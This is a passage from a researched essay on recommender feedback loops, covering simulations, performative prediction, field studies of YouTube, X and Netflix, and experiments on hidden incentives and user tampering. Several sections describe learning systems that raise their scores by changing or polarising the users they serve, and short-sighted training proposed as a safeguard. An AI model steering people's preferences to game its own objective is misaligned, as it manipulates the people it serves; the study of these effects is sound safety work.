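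Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that had access to each item's true value to each user. The four ranked items by popularity, by how well their attributes matched the user, by friends' choices, or by matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each user and item from past choices. In one set of runs, each model trained once after 50 rounds and stayed fixed for another 50. In the other, it first trained after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

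To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers compared each pair's score with the same pair's score under ideal recommendations.

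When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of overlap. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above that level, and the excess grew with each cycle without a matching gain in value for users. The users who fared worst also tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'. No user's tastes had changed, so the narrowing must have come from how the models learned.

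The simulation does not show that Monolith's updates, which arrive every minute, would narrow feeds faster than daily training. Each simulated round adds one choice by every user, whereas a minute on a real platform adds a small amount of data to an enormous history. Simulated users also have to consume something every round, so they cannot respond to a dull feed by closing the app.

### A stable model can still be the wrong one

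A model that stops changing when engineers retrain it may still not have found the right answer, as Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues explain in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome, as when a bank charges a risky-looking borrower more interest and so makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that people produce once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss on an example z. Retraining fits the next model to data produced under the last one:

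θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this retraining step returns the same parameters, which means the model is the best fit to the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate θ is evaluated on the data it would produce, D(θ). Retraining takes the data as given, so it does not search for that optimum.

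Their biased coin example, adapted here to videos, shows the difference. Suppose the model predicts that users will click on a video with a certain feature with probability 0.5 + θ. The true probability is 0.6 + 0.25θ, which rises with θ because a higher prediction gets the video a better position. For videos without the feature, the predicted probability is 0.5 − θ and the true one is 0.4 − 0.25θ. If θ starts at 0, users click on videos with the feature at a rate of 0.6, so retraining sets θ to 0.1. The higher prediction raises the click rate to 0.625, and the next retraining sets θ to 0.125. θ settles at about 0.133, where the predicted and actual rates are both about 0.633.

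That model is stable, and its average squared error is about 0.232. At θ = 0.2 the model would predict 0.70 when the true rate was 0.65, yet its error would be slightly lower, at 0.230. The higher prediction makes clicks easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. "Optimal" in this theory means only that prediction error is lowest, and users might be no happier.

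Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. γ describes how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is a half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

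If people react too strongly to predictions, there may be no stable point. Suppose a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home and a forecast of clear roads brings them all out. A model retrained on each day's traffic would keep alternating between the two forecasts and be wrong every time.

When people react weakly, retraining does little harm to prediction. The distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But the proof requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which deep networks generally do not have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the definitions in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters. The 2020 theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, so it does not cover users whose interests build up over time,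 as they do in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

The recommender stuck on topic A is stable in much the same way. It collects data only about A, and retraining on that data leads it to choose A again. An engineer who sees the parameters settle cannot tell from this whether the system has found the better topic. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting changes that a model's own predictions have caused in a data stream.

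### What studies of real platforms have found

Research on YouTube used to take two main forms. Panel studies recorded what people watched but not what YouTube had offered them. Audits recorded what YouTube offered to bots or volunteers, but could not show what a particular person would have watched without the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random suggestion from the sidebar and one took a random suggestion from the homepage. The team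 did this for 125 histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos.

The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had watched. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. The recommended videos did not become more extreme as the bots kept following recommendations.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos a moderate viewer had watched. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. So YouTube's recommender does respond when a viewer's behaviour changes, but faster in the sidebar than on the homepage.

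This is good evidence against the claim that, in early 2023, YouTube was steering existing far-right viewers towards ever more extreme videos. It does not cover the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also attribute the gap between the person and the bots to the person's own preferences, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. The bots had no opinions for recommendations to change, and they compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

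Researchers need human participants to study changes of opinion. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), including Chaney and Stewart, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. They made the recommendations more or less partisan and found no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged practical limits on how small an effect such experiments can detect. The result rules out a large, immediate effect but not a slow one.

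A longer experiment on X did find a change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. They could run the trial without the company's help because users in 2023 could choose between the two feeds.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and moved some of their political views to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Hostility between the parties did not change measurably. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

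Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so posts from them still appeared in the chronological feed. If that is right, much of a recommender's influence can remain after a company switches it off. But the roughly one-quarter of participants who had been using the chronological feed may be unlike those who kept the default, which could also explain some of the difference.

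*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether viewing narrows to fewer titles. It reports a 60-day test in 2025 on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. One group kept the starting version of the recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure.

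Aridor and colleagues' explanation resembles the problem of topic B. A recommender with little data about a title tends to recommend popular ones instead, and a better model can find the right audience with less data. For the most obscure titles, even a better model has too little data. All the authors worked for Netflix, and the test compares older and newer methods without isolating the effect of retraining. Viewing could also spread across more titles in total while each subscriber watched a narrower range.

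### Why simulations and field studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Chaney and colleagues counted the items consumed by simulated users whose preferences could not change, so an experiment that finds no change in political attitudes does not contradict them. The X and Netflix results are also compatible, since viewing can spread to more titles on Netflix while opinions shift on X.

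A simulation's result can also come from the user behaviour it assumes. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) describes a common assumption in which opinions and articles both have positions between −1 and 1, and the chance of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × position. A user with a mild opinion of 0.2 would click on an article that matches it 52 per cent of the time, and on the most extreme article on the same side 60 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, any recommender that maximises clicks will favour extremes. The simulation would give the wrong answer for the many real people who would find the extreme article off-putting.

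Simulated recommenders are often simpler than real ones, too. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewing to estimate that replacing the company's recommender with matrix factorisation, one of the methods Chaney and colleagues simulated, would reduce engagement by 4 per cent and make viewing much less diverse. Some of the narrowing in simulations may therefore be specific to older methods.

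Field experiments have limits too, because the models serving both groups in an A/B test usually learn from the same pool of past behaviour. If a decade of retraining has made everyone's feed more alike, it has affected both groups, so comparing them won't reveal the change. Detecting it would require separate communities, each with a recommender that learned only from its own members. A simulation can create these easily, but a platform would have to split its users and keep them apart for a long time.

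*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests a simulated mechanism in experiments with hundreds of people, whose choices changed the rankings during the experiment. The finding, stated in the title, suggests that the feedback loop can matter when real people take part. But a small experimental community still differs from a platform with years of data and staff who adjust the rankings.

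### The cost of exploration and reweighting

Exploration reduces clicks before it brings any benefit. If topic B's true rate had been 0.4, the 25 extra showings would have lost about two and a half clicks and changed nothing, and the recommender could not have predicted this. Platforms face the same choice for millions of items and many kinds of user. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that completely random recommendations would cut engagement on Netflix by 16 per cent and barely improve the diversity of viewing. If the loss grew in proportion to the amount of exploration, making one recommendation in a hundred random would cut engagement by about 0.16 per cent.

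Reweighting makes better use of data that a platform already has. Suppose half of 1,000 users are cooking fans, who click on 80 per cent of cooking videos, and the rest click on 20 per cent. The true average click rate is 50 per cent. A recommender that shows a cooking video to 90 per cent of the fans and 10 per cent of the others will record 370 clicks from 500 showings, a rate of 74 per cent. To correct this, engineers divide each click by the chance that the user would see the video. The 360 clicks from fans become 400 and the 10 from the others become 100, which gives 500 clicks per 1,000 users, or the true rate of 50 per cent.

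The correction becomes unreliable when the recommender rarely shows something. If only 1 per cent of the others, or five people, saw a cooking video, each click would count as 100. One click more or less would move the estimated average by 10 percentage points. If none of them ever saw one, there would be nothing to reweight. The method therefore depends on some exploration and on a record of how likely each recommendation was at the time. For this reason, Chaney and colleagues urge platforms to log information about the recommender along with users' behaviour. In a preliminary test, they found that reweighting could reduce the excess similarity between users and increase the value users got. YouTube has since built a similar correction into a recommender trained by reinforcement learning.

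Confounded data also distort the tests that engineers use to choose between models. Chaney and colleagues warn that testing on data gathered under one recommender makes new recommenders that resemble it look better. ByteDance tested its embedding tables on MovieLens, a set of film ratings from a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering. Similar methods will probably look better on MovieLens than they should.

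Reweighting estimates people's current tastes. If a feed has turned a mild interest in cooking into an obsession, the corrected data will still reflect the obsession. Chandrasekaran and colleagues try to address this by adding a penalty for extreme opinions to the recommender's objective. Their system estimates opinions from clicks, learns how recommendations change them, and adjusts what it shows. In simulations, it greatly reduced polarisation while keeping engagement high. To use it, a platform would have to infer its users' political opinions and decide which ones are too extreme.

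## The hidden-incentive experiments: when tuning favours changing the users

In the simulations of feedback loops, recommenders shifted people's interests or narrowed their choices as a side effect of learning. But platforms also compare versions of a recommender and keep the ones that score best, so they could end up favouring versions that score well because they change the users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small simulated environments to test whether this can happen.

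### Two ways to predict better

A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making recommendations that change the users so that they become easier to predict. Suppose a news site's recommender predicts correctly for 90 per cent of visits by sports fans and 50 per cent of visits by readers with varied tastes. If the two groups visit equally often, its accuracy is 70 per cent. If half of the readers with varied tastes get bored and leave, accuracy rises to about 77 per cent, although the predictions for those who remain are no better. The developers presumably wanted better predictions, but the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between better predictions and a change in the users.

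Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. The shift can be in the mix of users, as when readers with varied interests leave, or in what a given user does, as when those readers stay and start clicking on sport. It isn't always bad. A collision-warning system is meant to make drivers brake in time, and it changes its own data whenever they do.

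*Performative Power* (2022) separates the two ways of improving with a line of algebra, using the theory of Perdomo and colleagues. Let φ be the current model and θ its replacement, with D(θ) again standing for the data people produce under θ. Then

loss of θ on D(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

The first term measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they are now. The bracket measures steering, or how much the loss changes because people respond to the new model. In the earlier example of video clicks, raising θ from 0.133 to 0.2 would increase the error on current behaviour from 0.232 to 0.237. The users' response would then lower the error to 0.230, so the new model would score better overall despite fitting current users worse.

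### Why ordinary training misses the incentive

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's score. They call it revealed if a learner (a model in training) would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

Ordinary training usually hides the incentive to change users because each correction compares one prediction with one outcome. If today's recommendation makes the user more predictable next week, it reduces next week's errors but has no effect on today's correction.

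An outer loop is a process, human or automatic, that changes how a model is trained and keeps the versions that score best. It may judge a version after many training steps, when some of the delayed benefits have appeared. Krueger and colleagues tested an automatic kind, meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another.

Most of the experiments use population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of training steps, called the interval, it scores every learner and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including both their learned parameters and settings such as the learning rate. It then varies the settings at random and resumes training. Because it copies parameters, it can spread a behaviour that the training steps alone would never have produced.

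### A prediction task with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues call their two small environments unit tests, after the checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. The first is a supervised learning task in which a learner predicts two numbers each round and is penalised for the squared error on each.

The second number always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first number also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a hidden state. In one state the variance is σ², and in the other the number is always 0. The best prediction in either state is 0 for both numbers.

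The learner has a shortcut, because predicting more than 0.5 for the second number puts the next round in the easy state. Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average total error of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to its error on the second number but has no error on the first, so its average total error is about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

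Learners passed the test under ordinary training. The second number averages 0, so each correction tends to pull the learner's prediction of it back towards 0, and the calculation doesn't include the effect on the next round. With population-based training and a large population, learners often failed. High learning rates probably help to start these failures, because they make predictions jump about and leave some learners above 0.5 by chance. Those learners then get easy rounds and score well, so the copying step spreads them through the population.

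### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second unit test uses reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and receives rewards. The learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and its opponent's move is whatever it played itself in the previous round:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

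Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

The researchers set the learner's discount factor to zero, so its training counts only the present reward. The intended behaviour is therefore to defect, and a learner fails if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation counts as failure because here it stands for accepting a worse result now to create easier conditions later. A recommender would do the same if it gave slightly worse recommendations today that made its users more predictable next month.

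The learners almost always learned to defect without an outer loop, but they often cooperated under population-based training. They cooperated more when the population was larger and the intervals between copying steps were shorter. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusual learners that do well by cooperating, and short intervals provide more chances to copy them.

Short intervals led learners to cooperate, even when the interval was one step and the score was the reward from a single round. This is surprising if the only explanation is that the outer loop judges learners over a longer period. An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues helps to explain it. Suppose five learners all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so the copying step replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. In the next round the original defector gets −0.5, because it defected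 last time, while the new copy gets 0.5. One round later both get −0.5, the three cooperators still get 0, and copying starts to replace the defectors. A defector scores higher than a steady cooperator only in the first round after a switch, so a learner with a good score has usually been cooperating for a while.

Krueger and colleagues therefore propose two mechanisms, which they tested separately. An outer loop can add up results over a longer period, or it can pick up the correlation between a learner's current behaviour and the conditions its past behaviour created.

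For the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as the explanation predicts.

For the second, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here estimated the value of each action by averaging the immediate rewards that followed it. The learner usually repeats its last action, so each action's average comes mostly from rounds that followed the same action. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs the learner mostly cooperated, even without an outer loop or any weight on future rewards.

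The Q-learning result is fragile. The learner always learned to defect unless the researchers planted a memory of a bad reward for defecting and started it in the favourable state. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a learner will ignore the future just because its discount factor is zero. Later work also tries to use short-sighted training as a safeguard. For example, *MONA* (2025) proposes it as a remedy for systems that exploit their reward over several steps.

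### The simulated news recommender

The third environment is closer to a real recommender. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type *x* has a loyalty *g*, which determines how often it visits, and an interest *W* in each article type *a*. A small neural network, trained to predict clicks, chooses which type of article to put in the top position. Then two things change:

g for user type x rises by 0.03 × W for the recommended article

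W for the recommended article rises by 0.003, and the program rescales that user type's interests to a fixed total length

Users who like what they see return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. Because of the rescaling, a growing interest in one topic reduces the relative interest in the others. Krueger and colleagues based the effect on return visits on research into how people select media that suit them, and the effect on interests on studies in which people found a false story more believable if they had seen it before.

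The team ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the community. In half of the runs, population-based training scored the recommenders on accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst with copies of the best. The training didn't vary any settings, so any difference between the two kinds of run came from selection alone. The team repeated each kind 20 times from matching random starts.

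With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, so in this environment it will change them more even if selection never favours the change. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Users changed less under selection than under ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60 per cent, and more when it was above that. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can respond to the incentive.

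Selection brought larger changes only when the user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that they built the shifts into the environment, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality". The experiment is therefore evidence only about what selection adds when recommendations already change people.

### Context swapping

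The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up some reward, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Population-based training compares learners with each other, so helping a competitor lowers the cooperator's chance of being copied.

This worked well in the unit tests. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

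In the news simulation, swapping did not significantly affect how fast or how far the users changed under selection. The 20 communities started out identical but drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one might not suit the next. Swapping also slowed learning when there was no selection.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran a slightly modified version of the simulation with 100 random starts. Swapping reduced the change in interests at first, because it slowed learning. Later it increased the change, because recommenders trained on varied communities became more accurate. Farquhar et al. also point out that each recommender eventually returns to communities it has already influenced, so swapping can weaken the incentive but cannot remove it.

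Their alternative is to change the score used in the copying step. The new score is how well a recommender would have done if users' interests had stayed as they were at the start, so making users more predictable does not raise it. Two other versions instead use interests as they might have developed under random recommendations or by a fixed rule.

All three versions reduced the change in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they increased training time by less than 15 per cent. The reduction is stronger evidence for the original claim than the comparison at equal accuracy, because Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used to select recommenders. If the extra drift had come entirely from better predictions, the new score should have made little difference.

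Users' interests still drifted under the new score. They drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see. Removing an incentive to change people therefore does not protect them from changes caused by ordinary recommendations.

The new score is also hard to use outside a simulation because nobody can observe what a real user's interests would have been under different recommendations. Someone must also decide which changes count as improper. Farquhar and colleagues treated changing users' interests as improper but allowed the recommender to build loyalty, reasoning that people may fairly return to a service they like.

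### From simulations to A/B tests

Platforms' outer loops mostly consist of engineers who run A/B tests and release the winner, and they are much slower than the simulated loops. Farquhar and colleagues' run had 2,000 steps with selection every ten, or 200 rounds. A team that chose one winner every two weeks would need nearly eight years to complete that many. Large platforms run many tests at once, and language-model agents could speed up the cycle further. But each test is noisy, and seasonal changes and chance differences between groups could easily hide a small gain from making users more predictable.

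Many automatic tuning systems are also weaker than population-based training. Instagram's Explore page uses Bayesian optimisation, which searches over settings such as score weights and doesn't copy the parameters of a whole model that did well. Krueger and colleagues chose population-based training partly because it gives the outer loop unusually direct control. But a search over score weights could still favour a setting that changes users.

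The length of a test also matters less than which version receives its delayed effects. In an ordinary A/B test, each user stays with one version throughout. If that version makes the user more predictable in the first week, it benefits in the second, much like a learner that stays in its own environment. The versions often train on shared data, which gives competing versions some of the benefit, but the changed users stay with the version that changed them.

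*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how Pinterest's tuning system learns which score weights to use for each request to the home feed. On up to 1.25 per cent of requests, the system picks a set of weights at random and records the engagement with the items returned for that request. It does not credit those weights with anything the user does on a later visit. The random choice also removes the correlation that misled Q-learning, because the weights it picks are unrelated to those the user met before. In effect this is context swapping at every request, although the paper presents it as a way of collecting data.

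A platform could also use swapping to check whether a recommender has changed its users. At the end of an A/B test, engineers could exchange the two groups of users. If the winning version simply predicted better, it should keep most of its lead with the other version's users. If much of the lead stayed with its former users even under the other version, the winning version had probably changed them.

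No independent group appears to have published a replication of the unit tests or a test for the effect in a deployed recommender. In a later post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, one of the original researchers suggests adapting the prisoner's dilemma test to language models, but reports no results. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the wider research on predictions that affect outcomes, also finds a clear shortage of standard benchmarks and realistic datasets.

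### An incentive without the ability to use it

One reply to these doubts is that an incentive can exist before any system can act on it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines incentives by the structure of a situation, using a diagram of causes. In the diagrams it analyses, a system has an incentive to control something if the system's action can affect that thing and that thing can affect the system's score. A recommender rewarded for clicks meets this condition whenever recommendations can change a user's opinions and those opinions affect clicks. Neither the size of the model nor the speed of the outer loop is part of this condition.

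The news simulation partly supports this reply. Recommenders below 60 per cent accuracy showed no sign of the incentive, so a developer who tested only those would have found nothing wrong. The stronger recommenders had the same objective and the same kind of users. On this view, a platform that has not seen the effect may still see it after improving its models or automating its tuning.

But nearly every recommender that learns from clicks meets the structural condition, including ones that do no noticeable harm. The diagram doesn't show how much a recommender could gain by changing people, or whether it could always improve more easily by making better predictions. Later work on the theory of Perdomo and colleagues suggests that finding the most effective way to steer people is hard, because a platform can observe how they respond to a model only after deploying it. Searching by trial and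 error could take a very large number of deployments.

Developers can influence the incentive by choosing how to measure success. Pinterest's rule of crediting only the current request gives its tuning system little incentive to change users, but it also prevents the system from learning from slow harms, such as users gradually losing interest and leaving. To detect these harms, a platform has to follow the same users for weeks or months, or train directly for long-term reward. Both methods also give a version of the system credit for changing its users.

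## Recommenders trained for long-term reward, and the incentive to shift preferences

Platforms have a good reason to train for long-term reward, even though doing so gives a recommender credit for changing its users. A system trained only to maximise the next click can drive people away. Suppose that a user who is shown a sensational clip has a 60 per cent chance of clicking on it, and then closes the app. If shown a cooking lesson instead, the same user has a 50 per cent chance of clicking, and stays to see two more videos with the same chance of a click on each. Ranking by the next click favours the clip, but over the whole visit the clip brings an average of 0.6 clicks and the lesson 1.5.

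### The sum of future rewards

Reinforcement learning trains for that total by treating recommendation as a series of steps. The state is a summary of what the user has done so far, the action is the item the system shows next, and the reward is a number calculated from the response, such as the minutes watched. Each response also updates the state. A policy gives every possible action a probability in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

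R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, the clip's return is 0.6 and the lesson's is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405, or about 1.36. With γ at 0, the lesson's return falls to 0.5, below the clip's 0.6.

A later click adds the same amount to the sum of discounted rewards whether the system has learned a user's tastes or changed them. Developers choose the discount factor, γ, so they decide how much weight future clicks get.

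### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube put this approach into live use. The system, one of many candidate generators at YouTube, picks candidates for the homepage and the sidebar from millions of videos. A neural network stores the user's state as a list of numbers and updates it as the user watches videos. The reward reflects several kinds of activity, and a video that the user does not click gets a reward of zero.

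The return adds up rewards over four to ten hours, which is short for a system meant to serve long-term satisfaction. A taste that someone picks up in an afternoon could affect it, but a change in their political views over several months would barely affect it.

The training method is an older algorithm called REINFORCE. When the policy π recommends item *a* in state *s* and the return R follows, training moves the parameters in the direction

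R × ∇ log π(a | s)

The second part is the direction that makes this recommendation more likely in this state, and R sets the size of the step. Recommendations that lead to a lot of watching therefore become more common. Unlike a click model, which is trained to reduce the error between its prediction and what the user did, REINFORCE does not predict the user's response.

The formula assumes that π made the recommendations, but YouTube's records come from older versions of the policy and from other recommenders. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The older policy, β, shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often β showed it. The best item has ten times the reward of the worst but was shown a tenth as often, so the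 new policy chooses each of them about 4.5 per cent of the time.

The solution is a form of the reweighting described earlier for cooking videos. Training multiplies each example by an importance weight:

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

If the new policy would choose a video 10 per cent of the time and the older one chose it 2 per cent of the time, the example counts five times. With this correction, the policy in the simulation settles on the best item.

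The full weight also includes the same ratio for every later recommendation in the sequence, and another comparing how often each policy brings users into state *s*. Multiplying so many ratios makes the results vary widely, so Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current recommendation and cap it at e³, or about 20.

Dropping the later ratios also limits how well the policy can learn to plan. The returns in the logs reflect what happened when older recommenders chose the later videos. If a video made someone easier to please but the older recommenders never took advantage of that change, the video would get little credit. The limit is partial, because each new version produces logs for the next, and a strategy could build up over several rounds.

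The team also had to estimate β. YouTube had several recommenders running at once, many of them outside the team's control, and some followed fixed rules instead of choosing at random. The team therefore trained a second output of the network to predict which video the existing mixture of systems would choose, and used those predictions to correct the recommender's training.

Because YouTube shows several videos at once, Chen and colleagues also multiply the weight by K(1 − π)^(K−1), with K set to 16. When the policy gives a video a 1 per cent chance (π = 0.01), this factor is about 14, and training raises that chance quickly. At 30 per cent the factor is below 0.1, so training changes the video's chance very little and other good videos can gain probability too.

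### Live results at YouTube

Chen and colleagues tested each change in live experiments that ran for several days:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding exploratory data to training | +0.07% | not reported |
| Correcting for older policies | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting for lists of several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The correction for older policies also almost tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Raising the cap on the weight from about 20 to about 148 cut watch time by 0.52 per cent, perhaps because the policy learned too much from a few logged recommendations that happened to earn high rewards.

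*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains cannot be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test. The results show that YouTube gained from handling its logs better. But the models compared in each test had the same reward function, so the results do not show what YouTube gained by optimizing for the hours ahead instead of the next click.

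The results also do not establish that users were more satisfied. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign of greater enjoyment, although watch time had not changed significantly. They then counted the adjustment for lists as an improvement because watch time rose, although people viewed slightly fewer videos. Both interpretations may be right, but neither number directly measures how people felt about what they watched.

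In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) try to look further ahead by keeping some of the later ratios that the YouTube team dropped. They train a music recommender on a large public set of listening logs, with γ at 0.9. The reward is 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played. They estimate that the recommender earns a higher return per session than models trained to predict the next track. The estimates rely on logs and a learned model of how listeners respond, not on a live test.

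Matveev and colleagues also argue that recent live systems such as OneRec and OxygenREC use reinforcement learning to agree with a ranking model rather than to optimise long-term reward. If they are right, a platform can describe its recommender as using reinforcement learning even though the system has little incentive to plan ahead.

### When polarising a user pays

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) that a recommender trained for long-term engagement can learn to change its users' opinions so that they engage more. They call this user tampering.

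The argument starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records of the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Clicks therefore depend partly on interests that the records don't capture. Reading articles can change those interests, so the recommender meets the structural condition described earlier for an incentive to shift them.

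Even when that condition is met, a system can learn to tamper only if changing the user also raises its expected reward, and it still may not learn the strategy during training. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a trained policy exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

To see whether this happens, they simulated a recommender that offers a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article at each of 30 steps and earns 1 for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article this user sees multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. Right-wing users react to left-wing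 articles in the same way, and centrists do not change. This effect is a simplified version of a research finding that exposure to opposing views increased polarisation on social media.

Suppose the factor is 1.1. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44. After eight of those articles, the total gain exceeds the loss. A system that counted only the next click would never show this user the right-wing article.

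Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. For most of the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which helped it identify their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles until about halfway, and mainly left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user articles that matched that user's existing preferences. If opinions could not change, the run of opposing articles would only lose clicks, so this policy fits Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering. The system followed the same policy with users who were not in its training data.

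A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for ten steps and then staying with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy even though a safer one would have earned almost as much. The similar rewards also suggest that tampering gained the system very little over 30 steps. But the simple recommender also does some tampering, since about a third of its random choices would have been opposing articles.

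### Forecasting how preferences will change

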